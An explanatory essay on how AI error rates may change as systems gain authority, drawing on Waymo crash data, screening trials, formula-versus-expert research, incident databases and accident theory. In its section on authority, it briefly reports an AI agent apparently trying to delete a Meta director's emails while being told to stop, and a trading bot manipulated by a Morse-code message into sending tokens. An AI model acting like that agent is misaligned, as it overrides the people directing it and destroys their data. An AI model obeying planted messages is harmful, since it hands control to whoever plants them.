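# Will AI Systems Make More or Fewer Errors as They Are Given More Authority?

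## What an error rate is and how authority can change it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly make decisions that people used to make. For a long time their output was mostly advice. A doctor read the software's suggestion and then made the diagnosis, and a driver kept hold of the wheel. Now some of that output takes effect without anyone's approval. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and banks let software block a card when a purchase looks fraudulent. People disagree about how this handover will affect errors, and whether machines will end up making fewer of them than people in the same jobs. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people mean different things by "error rate".

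### Counting errors

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by all decisions of a stated kind. A car adjusts its speed and steering continuously, so nobody can sensibly count its decisions, and analysts divide by a measure of exposure such as miles driven. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

The error count is the total number of errors, and it can grow even while the rate falls. Waymo's rate over 271.3 million miles works out to about 182 injury crashes. If the company doubled its mileage and the rate stayed the same, it would have about 364.

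Severity is how much harm an error does. Waymo's cars have 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag goes off, and 0.01 in which someone is seriously injured or killed. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo had to report to the federal regulator, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. An error rate that counts minor and severe errors alike can fall while the worst errors become more common. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles to make one statistically meaningful.

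An error rate also depends on the unit counted. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

### Misses and false alarms

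A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a failure to flag something that is there, such as a cancer on a scan or a pedestrian in the road. A false alarm flags something that is not there, as when a radiologist calls back a healthy woman or a car brakes because its software mistook a harvest moon for a red light.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows why misses and false alarms need separate figures. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared two ways of reading scans from about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI sent some scans to one radiologist and some to two, and also helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening with AI missed 19.5% of cancers, while standard screening missed 26.2%. In both groups, 1.5% of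 the women without cancer got a false alarm. Because few women have cancer, each group had roughly 15 false alarms and fewer than two misses per thousand women. The overall error rate is therefore about 1.6 or 1.7% in both groups, and a reader who saw only that number would conclude that AI had made almost no difference.

Sometimes more errors are the better result. Debevoise & Plimpton, an American law firm, gives the example of a dermatologist and a machine that are each right about 90% of moles but make different mistakes. If the patient gets a biopsy whenever either suspects cancer, total errors go up and missed cancers go down. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and the doctor and machine each judge 90% of the cancerous moles and 90% of the benign ones correctly, independently of one another. The doctor alone makes 100 errors, of which 10 are missed cancers. With biopsies whenever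 either suspects cancer, there are 172 errors, of which one is a missed cancer. If their errors were correlated, meaning they tended to fall on the same moles, the second opinion would catch fewer of the cancers the doctor missed.

### What makes a decision wrong

Counting errors requires a way to establish afterwards what the right decision was. Crashes are fairly easy to identify because they leave a damaged car, an inflated airbag or an injured person, but a crash is not quite the same as a driving error. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious recent crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault began when a front wheel came off, a mechanical failure unrelated to the driving software. Crash figures for human drivers are incomplete because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury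 crashes to the police, so analysts have to correct for the gap.

The result also depends on which crashes are counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars' overall crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' and their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

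In cancer screening, doctors learn only later whether a result was correct. The Swedish researchers counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Errors are harder to identify in court decisions, especially in sentencing. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) describes a bail judge's objective as narrow and measurable, which is to release most defendants while limiting the risk of misconduct before trial. A sentence has several purposes. The federal statute (GovInfo, *Imposition of a sentence*) requires it to reflect the seriousness of the offence, deter crime, protect the public and provide the defendant with needed training or medical care. Two judges may both follow the statute and give sentences of four and six years for the same crime, and no later event will show which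 judge was wrong.

Even bail records are incomplete, because nobody finds out whether a defendant the judge detained would have behaved well if released. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. According to D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the core of the problem is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

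Researchers measure reoffending with proxies, and each has its own errors. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* counts only a new conviction as reoffending. Counting arrests would have included people the police wrongly suspected, but convictions miss every crime that nobody detected or proved. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts nonetheless use forecasts of reoffending when deciding on bail, sentencing and probation. The error rate of such a forecast measures how often it wrongly predicts what someone will do, but a judge passing sentence must also decide what that person deserves.

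### The human baseline

The human baseline is the error rate of people doing the same job on the same cases. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends giving people and machines the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers publish the statistical uncertainty of the human score and any important difference between the human and AI tests.

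A human baseline also depends on which people are chosen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a test of general ability but would be a poor baseline for reading mammograms. The Swedish trial used radiologists working in pairs. Waymo uses everyone who drives in its cities, including drunk and distracted drivers. That fairly represents the traffic its cars join, but it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses such a driver as a model in other research, but it has no crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

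### Levels of authority

Authority is how far a system's output takes effect without a person's approval. Three levels are enough for most purposes:

- The system advises. Software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, and nothing happens until a radiologist acts on it.
- The system decides under review. A car brakes by itself while a driver watches and can override it.
- The system decides alone. A robotaxi turns left across traffic with nobody in the driver's seat.

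One system can have different levels of authority for different decisions. In the Swedish trial, the software only advised on whether a scan showed cancer, but its sorting determined how many radiologists would read each scan. Waymo's cars make decisions in traffic on their own but can contact a remote worker for information in unusual situations.

Engineers have drawn up finer scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a recent scale for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little or no human input between steps. It ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work throughout,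 an approver gives consent only at specified risky points, and an observer can do little more than watch.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, and can let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined work. If they are right, we can't infer a system's accuracy from its authority, and the two can grow at different speeds.

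Giving a system more authority can change its error rate even when the system itself stays the same. Removing the reviewer also removes the reviewer's corrections, though these may have been few, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). More authority can also change which cases the system handles. An organisation that trusts a system more will tend to give it harder work and widen its operating domain, the set of conditions in which it may act. Often the system's own confidence determines which cases go to a person. This depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right.

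### How the mix of cases moves the rate

The case mix is the shares of easy and hard cases among those a system handles. It enters the overall rate through a simple weighted sum:

overall error rate = sum over case types of (share of cases × error rate on that type)

A hypothetical system handles mostly easy cases in its first year and mostly hard ones by its third. Over the same period, its developers halve its error rate on both kinds of case.

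| | Share of cases, year 1 | Share of cases, year 3 | System's error rate, year 1 | System's error rate, year 3 | People's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 40% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 60% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Overall, year 1 mix | | | 1.9% | | 2.6% |
| Overall, year 3 mix | | | | 3.2% | 5.6% |

In year 1 the sum is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10%, or 1.9%. In year 3 it is 0.40 × 0.5% + 0.60 × 5%, or 3.2%. The system's overall error rate rose by about two thirds, even though it improved on both types of case and now makes errors at a lower rate than people on each. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With the year 3 error rates, the overall rate exceeds its year 1 level once hard cases make up more than about 31% of the total. If the yearly workload also grew from 100,000 decisions to a million, the number of errors would rise from 1,900 to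 32,000.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a group of average drivers moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, their injury crash rate could more than triple without any of them driving worse. Waymo therefore weights its human benchmark by where its own cars drive, including which parts of each city.

People often confuse three comparisons here, and the invented system gives a different verdict on each:

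- Against its own past, it went from 1.9% to 3.2%. To find out whether the system itself got worse, an analyst has to hold the mix still, and on the year 1 mix its rate fell from 1.9% to 0.95%.
- Against people on the same cases, it wins in year 3 by 3.2% to 5.6%. This is the comparison that matters for deciding who should do the work.
- Against people on the cases they used to handle, it loses by 3.2% to 2.6%. But this sets a machine with mostly hard cases against people with mostly easy ones.

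The mix of cases can also make a system look better than it is. In year 1, the system had a lower overall error rate than people but a higher one on hard cases, 10% compared with 8%. A manager who looked only at the overall rate might have given the system the hard cases too early.

All of this assumes that someone has measured the error rate on each type of case. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and those it now meets. A change in the mix of familiar cases is a mild form of it. The harder form introduces cases for which nobody has measured an error rate. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with no appreciable snowfall and leaves out freeways because the cars have driven too few miles there, so its figure of 0.67 is not a forecast for driving on freeways or in heavy snow. Even a small share of unfamiliar cases can raise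 the overall error rate substantially. If a system errs on 1% of its usual work, and 5% of its workload becomes a new kind of case on which it errs 20% of the time, its overall rate nearly doubles, to 1.95%.

The forecasts differ mainly on which of these quantities will change fastest. Some predict that error rates will fall because developers will improve the systems faster than organisations give them harder work. Others predict that rates will rise because authority will spread to difficult and unfamiliar cases before accuracy catches up, while people check less of the work. A third group predicts that rates will stay roughly flat because organisations will respond to each gain in accuracy by handing over harder work. Still others predict that rates will rise while systems are new to a job, then fall once developers have learned from the failures.

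## The case that error rates will fall below those of people

People who expect machines to make fewer errors usually start by arguing that human judgement is less accurate than we like to think and varies from one person to the next, so the standard to beat is low. Developers can also correct a mistake in every copy of a system with one fix, whereas each new doctor or driver has to learn afresh. On this view, a system that is slightly better than people today will be far better later, and holding it back in the meantime leads to avoidable deaths.

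### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, someone puts the facts into a formula or table drawn up in advance. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces the book's main finding that in all but one of 16 to 20 relevant studies, the statistical predictions were about as good as the experts' or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, explain that the one exception contained a statistical mistake and should have counted as a tie.

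One of the studies compared how well a clerk and counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. The clerk put each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test into a formula. The counsellors had the same two numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The clerk's predictions had a correlation of .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The counsellors' predictions had correlations of .35 and .69. Meehl did not consider the difference significant, but the counsellors were no more accurate than the clerk despite their extra information.

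Meehl was cautious about generalizing from these results because little was known about how skilled the experts were, and researchers had tested some of the formulas on the same people whose records they had used to build them, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Nearly all the studies were also limited to predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness.

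In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pooled 136 earlier studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. According to Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A gap like 60% correct against 50% counted as a clear difference. The researchers left out studies in which experts could decline to judge the hardest cases but the formula had to judge them all. In most of the remaining studies, the expert had more information than the formula, and the expert never had less. The eight studies that favoured experts had no field or profession in common.

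Formulas were more accurate than experts in 47% of the studies and at least as accurate in 94%. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but replacing an expert with an equally accurate formula doesn't reduce errors.

### Why crude formulas do well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes asked how good a formula has to be to predict better than people do. He wanted to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. He took each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college, put the three on a common scale and added them up, without trying to find the best weights. The total had a correlation of .48 with the later ratings, compared with .19 for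 the admissions committee's own assessments.

The committee's figure is shaky. It covers only 23 of the 111 students, and the committee had admitted all of them, so its assessments probably varied little, which lowers a correlation. But Dawes reports four other comparisons with similar results. In each, he and a colleague tried formulas with equal weights and formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each factor so that, for example, better grades always counted in a student's favour. They also looked at formulas that imitated the judges, which researchers had fitted to the judges' predictions without using the actual outcomes.

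| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

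All figures are correlations with the actual outcome. Formulas built to imitate the judges predicted the outcome better than the judges did in every comparison. One explanation is that a formula keeps a judge's general policy and drops the effects of mood and distraction. But formulas with random weights did about as well, which suggests that the judges' particular weights added little.

Dawes concluded that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". An admissions officer may know that test scores and grades both matter, but still has to decide whether a score of 750 with a grade average of 3.3 is better than 680 with 3.7. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. A formula that combined the features they had recorded predicted how long the patients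 lived, but their overall ratings did not.

The exact weights matter little as long as each has the right sign. For example, one person might score applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated measures that each have a variance of 1. The covariance of the two scores is 2 + 2 = 4 and each score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or .80. The two people would therefore rank most applicants similarly, even though they disagree about which measure matters more.

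*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells the simplest of Dawes's examples, a formula that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. No expert made predictions about these couples, so the formula's accuracy can't be compared with an expert's.

A machine can predict better than people and still be inaccurate. A correlation of .48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the professors' ratings. A dean who saw similar figures told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable, since careers also depend on luck, illness and the colleagues people happen to meet. If he is right, a machine's error rate could fall below people's but remain well above zero.

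### Noise

In *Noise*, an article for business readers, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) attribute the advantage of formulas mainly to consistency. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, while bias is a tendency to err in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads four pounds too low is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy.

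Researchers measure noise by giving the same case files to several professionals, who assess them independently. They then divide the difference between each pair of assessments by the pair's average, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. When Kahneman and colleagues did this at two financial firms, executives expected differences of 5% to 10%. The differences averaged 48% at one firm and 60% at the other.

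The best-known audit, conducted at an insurance company, comes from a later book, also called *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters settling the same claim. The three asked 828 executives from various industries what they had expected, and the typical answer was 10%. Kahneman said in *Our Noisy Minds*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, that the 55% figure prompted him to write the book.

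If one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700, the quotes differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. These errors do not cancel out. The trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership points out that the low quote may win unprofitable business while the high one sends a customer to a competitor.

For repeated judgements of one case, bias and noise combine in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

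Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right premium is $10,000, and underwriters quote $11,000 on average with a standard deviation of $2,000. Their average squared error is 1,000² + 2,000², or 5 million. A formula that always returns $11,500 has a squared error of 1,500², or 2.25 million. The formula is further off than the underwriters' average quote, but each customer deals with only one underwriter, so the formula is usually the safer choice.

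Firms can also reduce noise without a machine. Averaging the judgments of four independent underwriters would halve the noise and give an average squared error of 1,000² + 1,000², or 2 million. That is slightly better than the formula, though it takes four people's time. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of their book, recommends averaging several opinions as one way to make human decisions more consistent.

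The argument from noise is also weaker for some jobs than for others. Kahneman and colleagues found noise in insurance, medicine and lending, but they say driving and high-level chess have little or none, because people practise them with quick and clear feedback. The case for driverless cars therefore has to rest on other human failings, such as drunkenness, distraction and tiredness, and on how machines learn.

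### One correction for every copy

Drivers learn from their own near misses but mostly not from those of other drivers. If a robotaxi company finds that its software misjudges cyclists, engineers can change the software, test it and send the new version to every car. One car's mistake might therefore be enough to prevent the same mistake across the fleet.

In some jobs, people don't seem to learn much from experience. In the audits by Kahneman and colleagues, employees with at least five years in the job disagreed by 46% at one firm and 62% at the other, almost the same as employees overall. Grove and Meehl likewise found that experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against formulas. The likely reason is poor feedback. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and until then learns mostly from the opinions of colleagues and managers.

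But developers need feedback too. Because of the selective labels problem, they never find out which applicants a bank was wrong to reject, so they can't correct those mistakes in any copy of the system. The jobs in which people learn least from experience are often the ones in which developers get the least feedback. Driving is the most favourable case for shared learning, because crashes and near misses are visible at once and cars can record what led up to them.

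People can share corrections too. After an accident, a hospital can change its procedures and retrain all its staff. Software still spreads corrections faster and more reliably, since a nurse can forget the new procedure or skip it when busy. But an update that fixes one kind of case can make a system worse at another, and a bad update also reaches every copy. One company's correction also doesn't improve its competitors' systems.

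### The cost of waiting

If systems improve with use, there is a case for using them before they are very good. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND tested this for driverless cars. They modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved, how quickly people bought them and how safe ordinary cars became.

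In one future, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they cover 80% of all miles driven in the United States. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In another future, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which reach buyers only in 2040. People then adopt them faster, in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future. Waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any of the 500 futures.

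Faster learning probably explains only part of the difference, since the early cars are nearly perfect by 2035 and the delayed ones by 2040. RAND calls time the most important factor. Drivers replace their cars slowly, so a 20-year head start puts many more safe cars on the road.

Most of the benefit also comes late. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 1% of the miles that year, they would have prevented about 37 of those deaths. The argument for early release depends on the cars later becoming much safer and much more common. The model assumes steady improvement, so it cannot show that error rates will fall. It does show how many more people could die if error rates would fall but release is delayed.

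Kalra and Groves knew that crashes might provoke a public backlash. Kalra warned that a backlash could stop the whole industry and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. Her conclusion was more moderate than the numbers: "The right answer is probably somewhere in between." RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

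RAND's starting point of a 10% improvement over human drivers now looks modest for at least one company. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 82% below its human benchmark, although RAND's model counts deaths rather than injuries. The argument is harder to apply to hospitals or courts, because someone must first show that the system is already a little better than people. Even for cars, there was no accepted way to show this when Kalra and Groves were writing.

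### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception to the rule that formulas predict better than people. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be foolish to stick with the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it.

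Defenders of formulas accept this, but they doubt that many real cases are like it. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on an evening out is obvious. The facts that tempt an expert to overrule a formula are usually more like a good impression in an interview. In one study in Meehl's book, which Pollock excerpts, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the result was only borderline significant. The 136 studies are less direct evidence for the same view. In most of them, experts had extra information and so a chance to notice exceptions like a broken leg, yet they clearly beat the formulas only eight times.

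Dawes also argues that exceptions can be unfair. An admissions officer who admits a talented applicant despite a low score has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Kahneman and colleagues would still let managers override an algorithm in clear-cut cases.

Broken-leg cases, in which a rare fact makes a formula's prediction wrong, barely affect its average error rate. If a formula is wrong in 10% of ordinary cases, and one case in a thousand is a broken-leg case, its overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.09%. The rare error matters far more when a child runs out from behind a lorry than when the formula is predicting a trip to the cinema, so a good average error rate is not enough to settle whether a machine should decide alone.

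Modern AI weakens Meehl's exception somewhat. A language model that reads a note about the broken leg can take it into account, even though nobody created a variable for it in advance. But a system that can respond to any detail can also respond to irrelevant ones, and the old formulas did well partly because they ignored nearly all details.

### From fixed predictions to open settings

In these studies, people had already decided what to predict, chosen the relevant facts and recorded them in a usable form, so the formula only had to produce one number. Dawes limited his claim that statistical prediction is better to cases where the formula and the expert used the same codable information, and wrote that a linear model "cannot replace the expert in deciding such things as 'what to look for'". An AI agent fixing a fault in a company's software has to work out what to look for, choose what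 to do and then deal with the consequences. It takes over the part of the work that Dawes thought people did well, which the old studies never tested machines on.

Grove and Meehl partly answered this in their reply to therapists who said that their job was to change behaviour, not predict it. They argued that people choose a treatment because they expect it to work better than the alternatives, so every choice of action depends on a prediction. Better predictions should therefore help in open settings too. But prediction is only part of acting well. A car's software can correctly predict that a pedestrian will step into the road and still brake too late.

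They also answer the worry that a formula developed in one clinic may not work in another, which is a kind of distribution shift. If a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places and loses 10% when it moves, it will probably still be ahead. The clinicians have usually trained somewhere else too, so their habits may not fit the new clinic. And staff can check the formula by recording its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This argument is convincing for a clinic much like the others, but less so for a system moving into conditions unlike any its developers have tested, or for errors too rare to show up in a few hundred cases.

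Sibony and Sunstein have extended the argument from simple formulas to algorithms in general. They wrote in 2021 that "algorithms already perform better than human judges at many tasks", and gave reading some types of X-rays as an example. They do not think machines should replace people everywhere, because an algorithm may cost too much or learn bias from its training data, and people may reasonably expect a hearing from a qualified human.

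Their main reason for trusting algorithms is that the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That is true of Dawes's sums, but often false of the language models behind today's chatbots and agents. Companies usually run these models with some randomness in the choice of words, so the same question can get different answers. A small change in wording can also change the answer. An insurer could test such a system for noise by giving it the same policy to price many times, as the researchers did with the underwriters.

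## The case that errors will become more frequent and more serious

The hopeful forecast depends on developers finding and fixing mistakes before they do too much damage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts they can keep up. In 2016 he predicted that AI failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious as systems grew more capable. His evidence was weak, but stronger arguments for a similar conclusion draw on how complicated systems fail and how competition affects the people who run them.

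### A timeline of failures

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016. The list starts with the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real-world problems. Later entries include a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, a factory robot that killed a man in 2015 and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. Yampolskiy sees an exponential trend in the list and extends it into the future.

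Ten of the 16 failures on Yampolskiy's list date from 2015 and 2016, but this doesn't show that AI systems were failing at a higher rate. Far more systems were in use in 2016 than in 1959, and calculating a rate would require counting the successes too. Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for suggesting examples, and people remember recent news best, so recent failures may be overrepresented. The 2016 entries also include a single game that a Go program lost to a world champion, although the program won the match 4–1.

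He also included only the first failure of each kind, so a second robot that killed someone would not have counted. The list therefore shows how varied AI failures are. It will grow whenever people use AI for something new, even if every existing system is improving.

Yampolskiy generalizes from the list that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. This rule is probably true, but it applies both to a system that fails once in ten cases and to one that fails once in ten billion.

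### Failures beyond recovery

Yampolskiy bases his forecast that errors will become more serious on a comparison with computer security. When hackers break into a company's computers, somebody loses money or privacy, and engineers fix the flaw. He argues that with a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person, there would be no second chance, because a single failure of its safety mechanism might kill everyone. Making successful attacks rarer, the usual goal in computer security, would therefore not be enough. The mechanism could never be allowed to fail, and he thinks no security system can achieve that forever.

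For a failure like this, the average error rate matters less than the chance that it ever happens. If that chance stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If engineers instead halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance would never exceed about 2%. So failure is not inevitable if the risk shrinks fast enough.

Yampolskiy answers that engineers normally reduce risk by learning from failures, which they could not do after this one. He accepts that a person could stand in for an AI of roughly human ability in a test of safety mechanisms, but he sees no way to run such a test for anything more capable. His argument is therefore strongest for systems that differ greatly from all earlier ones. It is of little use for predicting whether software that assesses loan applications will make more errors next year.

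### What incident databases count

Researchers now keep much longer lists than Yampolskiy's. The AI Incident Database, which is open and edited by people, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. A separate OECD monitor, which scans news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

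These error counts have no denominator, so they can't show an error rate, and the counts themselves are unreliable. *From Incidents to Insights (2025)* says that the database depends on journalists, who favour surprising or controversial stories, and that it captures only a very small fraction of the incidents they report, almost all from English-language media. It also warns that incident records in general tend to reflect how people report incidents more than how often things go wrong.

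Editors' choices also affect the totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, over a third more than the 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton chose to search the country's local news for older cases. Another is about an earthquake in February 2023. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

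Many of the incidents are not machine errors. The 148 entries include 27 about scams and impersonation, 25 about political influence operations and 12 about fake sexual images. In most of these, the AI did what its user wanted, so a forecast about wrong decisions has to leave those cases out.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention. The share is not an error rate, and it may have fallen only because journalists are writing more about investment and new products.

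Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed organisations about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025. In each year, 8% reported at least one. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This increase may reflect more incidents per use of AI, or just more use.

### Incidents per use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether AI incidents are increasing faster than AI use, which incident counts alone cannot show. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and insurers need to know whether the risk is growing faster than the business. The report combines several measures of incidents, including database entries, lawsuits, banned accounts and harmful content that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, and compares them with measures of use, such as the number of users and what businesses spend on AI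 models.

Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew about 3.8-fold while use grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When the researchers left out any one measure, the fall was still between 69% and 89%.

This is better evidence than a raw count, but it has serious gaps. Trout and colleagues suspect that a shrinking share of incidents gets reported as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if nothing had improved. But the reported share would have to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level in two years to explain the whole fall. The result also depends on which measures are used. For OpenAI alone, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The counts of actions and reports also partly reflect how hard the company looks for violations.

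*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. The estimates rely on OpenAI's reports about its own users and models, and assume that other chatbots are similar.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
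| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful or inadequate response | 60% | 33% |

The error count rose by two thirds while the error rate fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues are not very sure of this. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they give a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining 32% of cases, the trends were too weak to classify. Their search of the AI Incident Database also shows that raw counts can be misleading. It produced a count of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, mostly because two of the later entries each described a large number of cases.

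Errors can become more serious even as error rates fall. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But heavier use would produce this pattern even if the average error did no more harm than before. If one error in a million contributes to a death, 100,000 errors will probably contribute to none, and 10 million will contribute to about ten.

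Greater authority is a separate reason to expect more serious errors. Atherton lists one case in which an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta who was telling it to stop, and another in which someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot send $200,000 in digital tokens. A chatbot that can only talk may make the same misjudgements, but it can't delete emails or send money.

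### Normal accidents

Most of these figures come from people chatting with AI, so they are weak evidence about systems that act alone. Research on accidents in older technologies is a useful guide to those systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how careful their staff are, because of how their parts are connected.

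Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom spreads before somebody notices. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow worried most about systems with both properties, such as nuclear power plants.

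His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not help because someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Because other instruments suggested that there was too much water in the system, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators could have managed each fault by itself, but nobody had prepared for the combination.

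Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are common. He also thought extra safety devices help less than engineers expect, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others.

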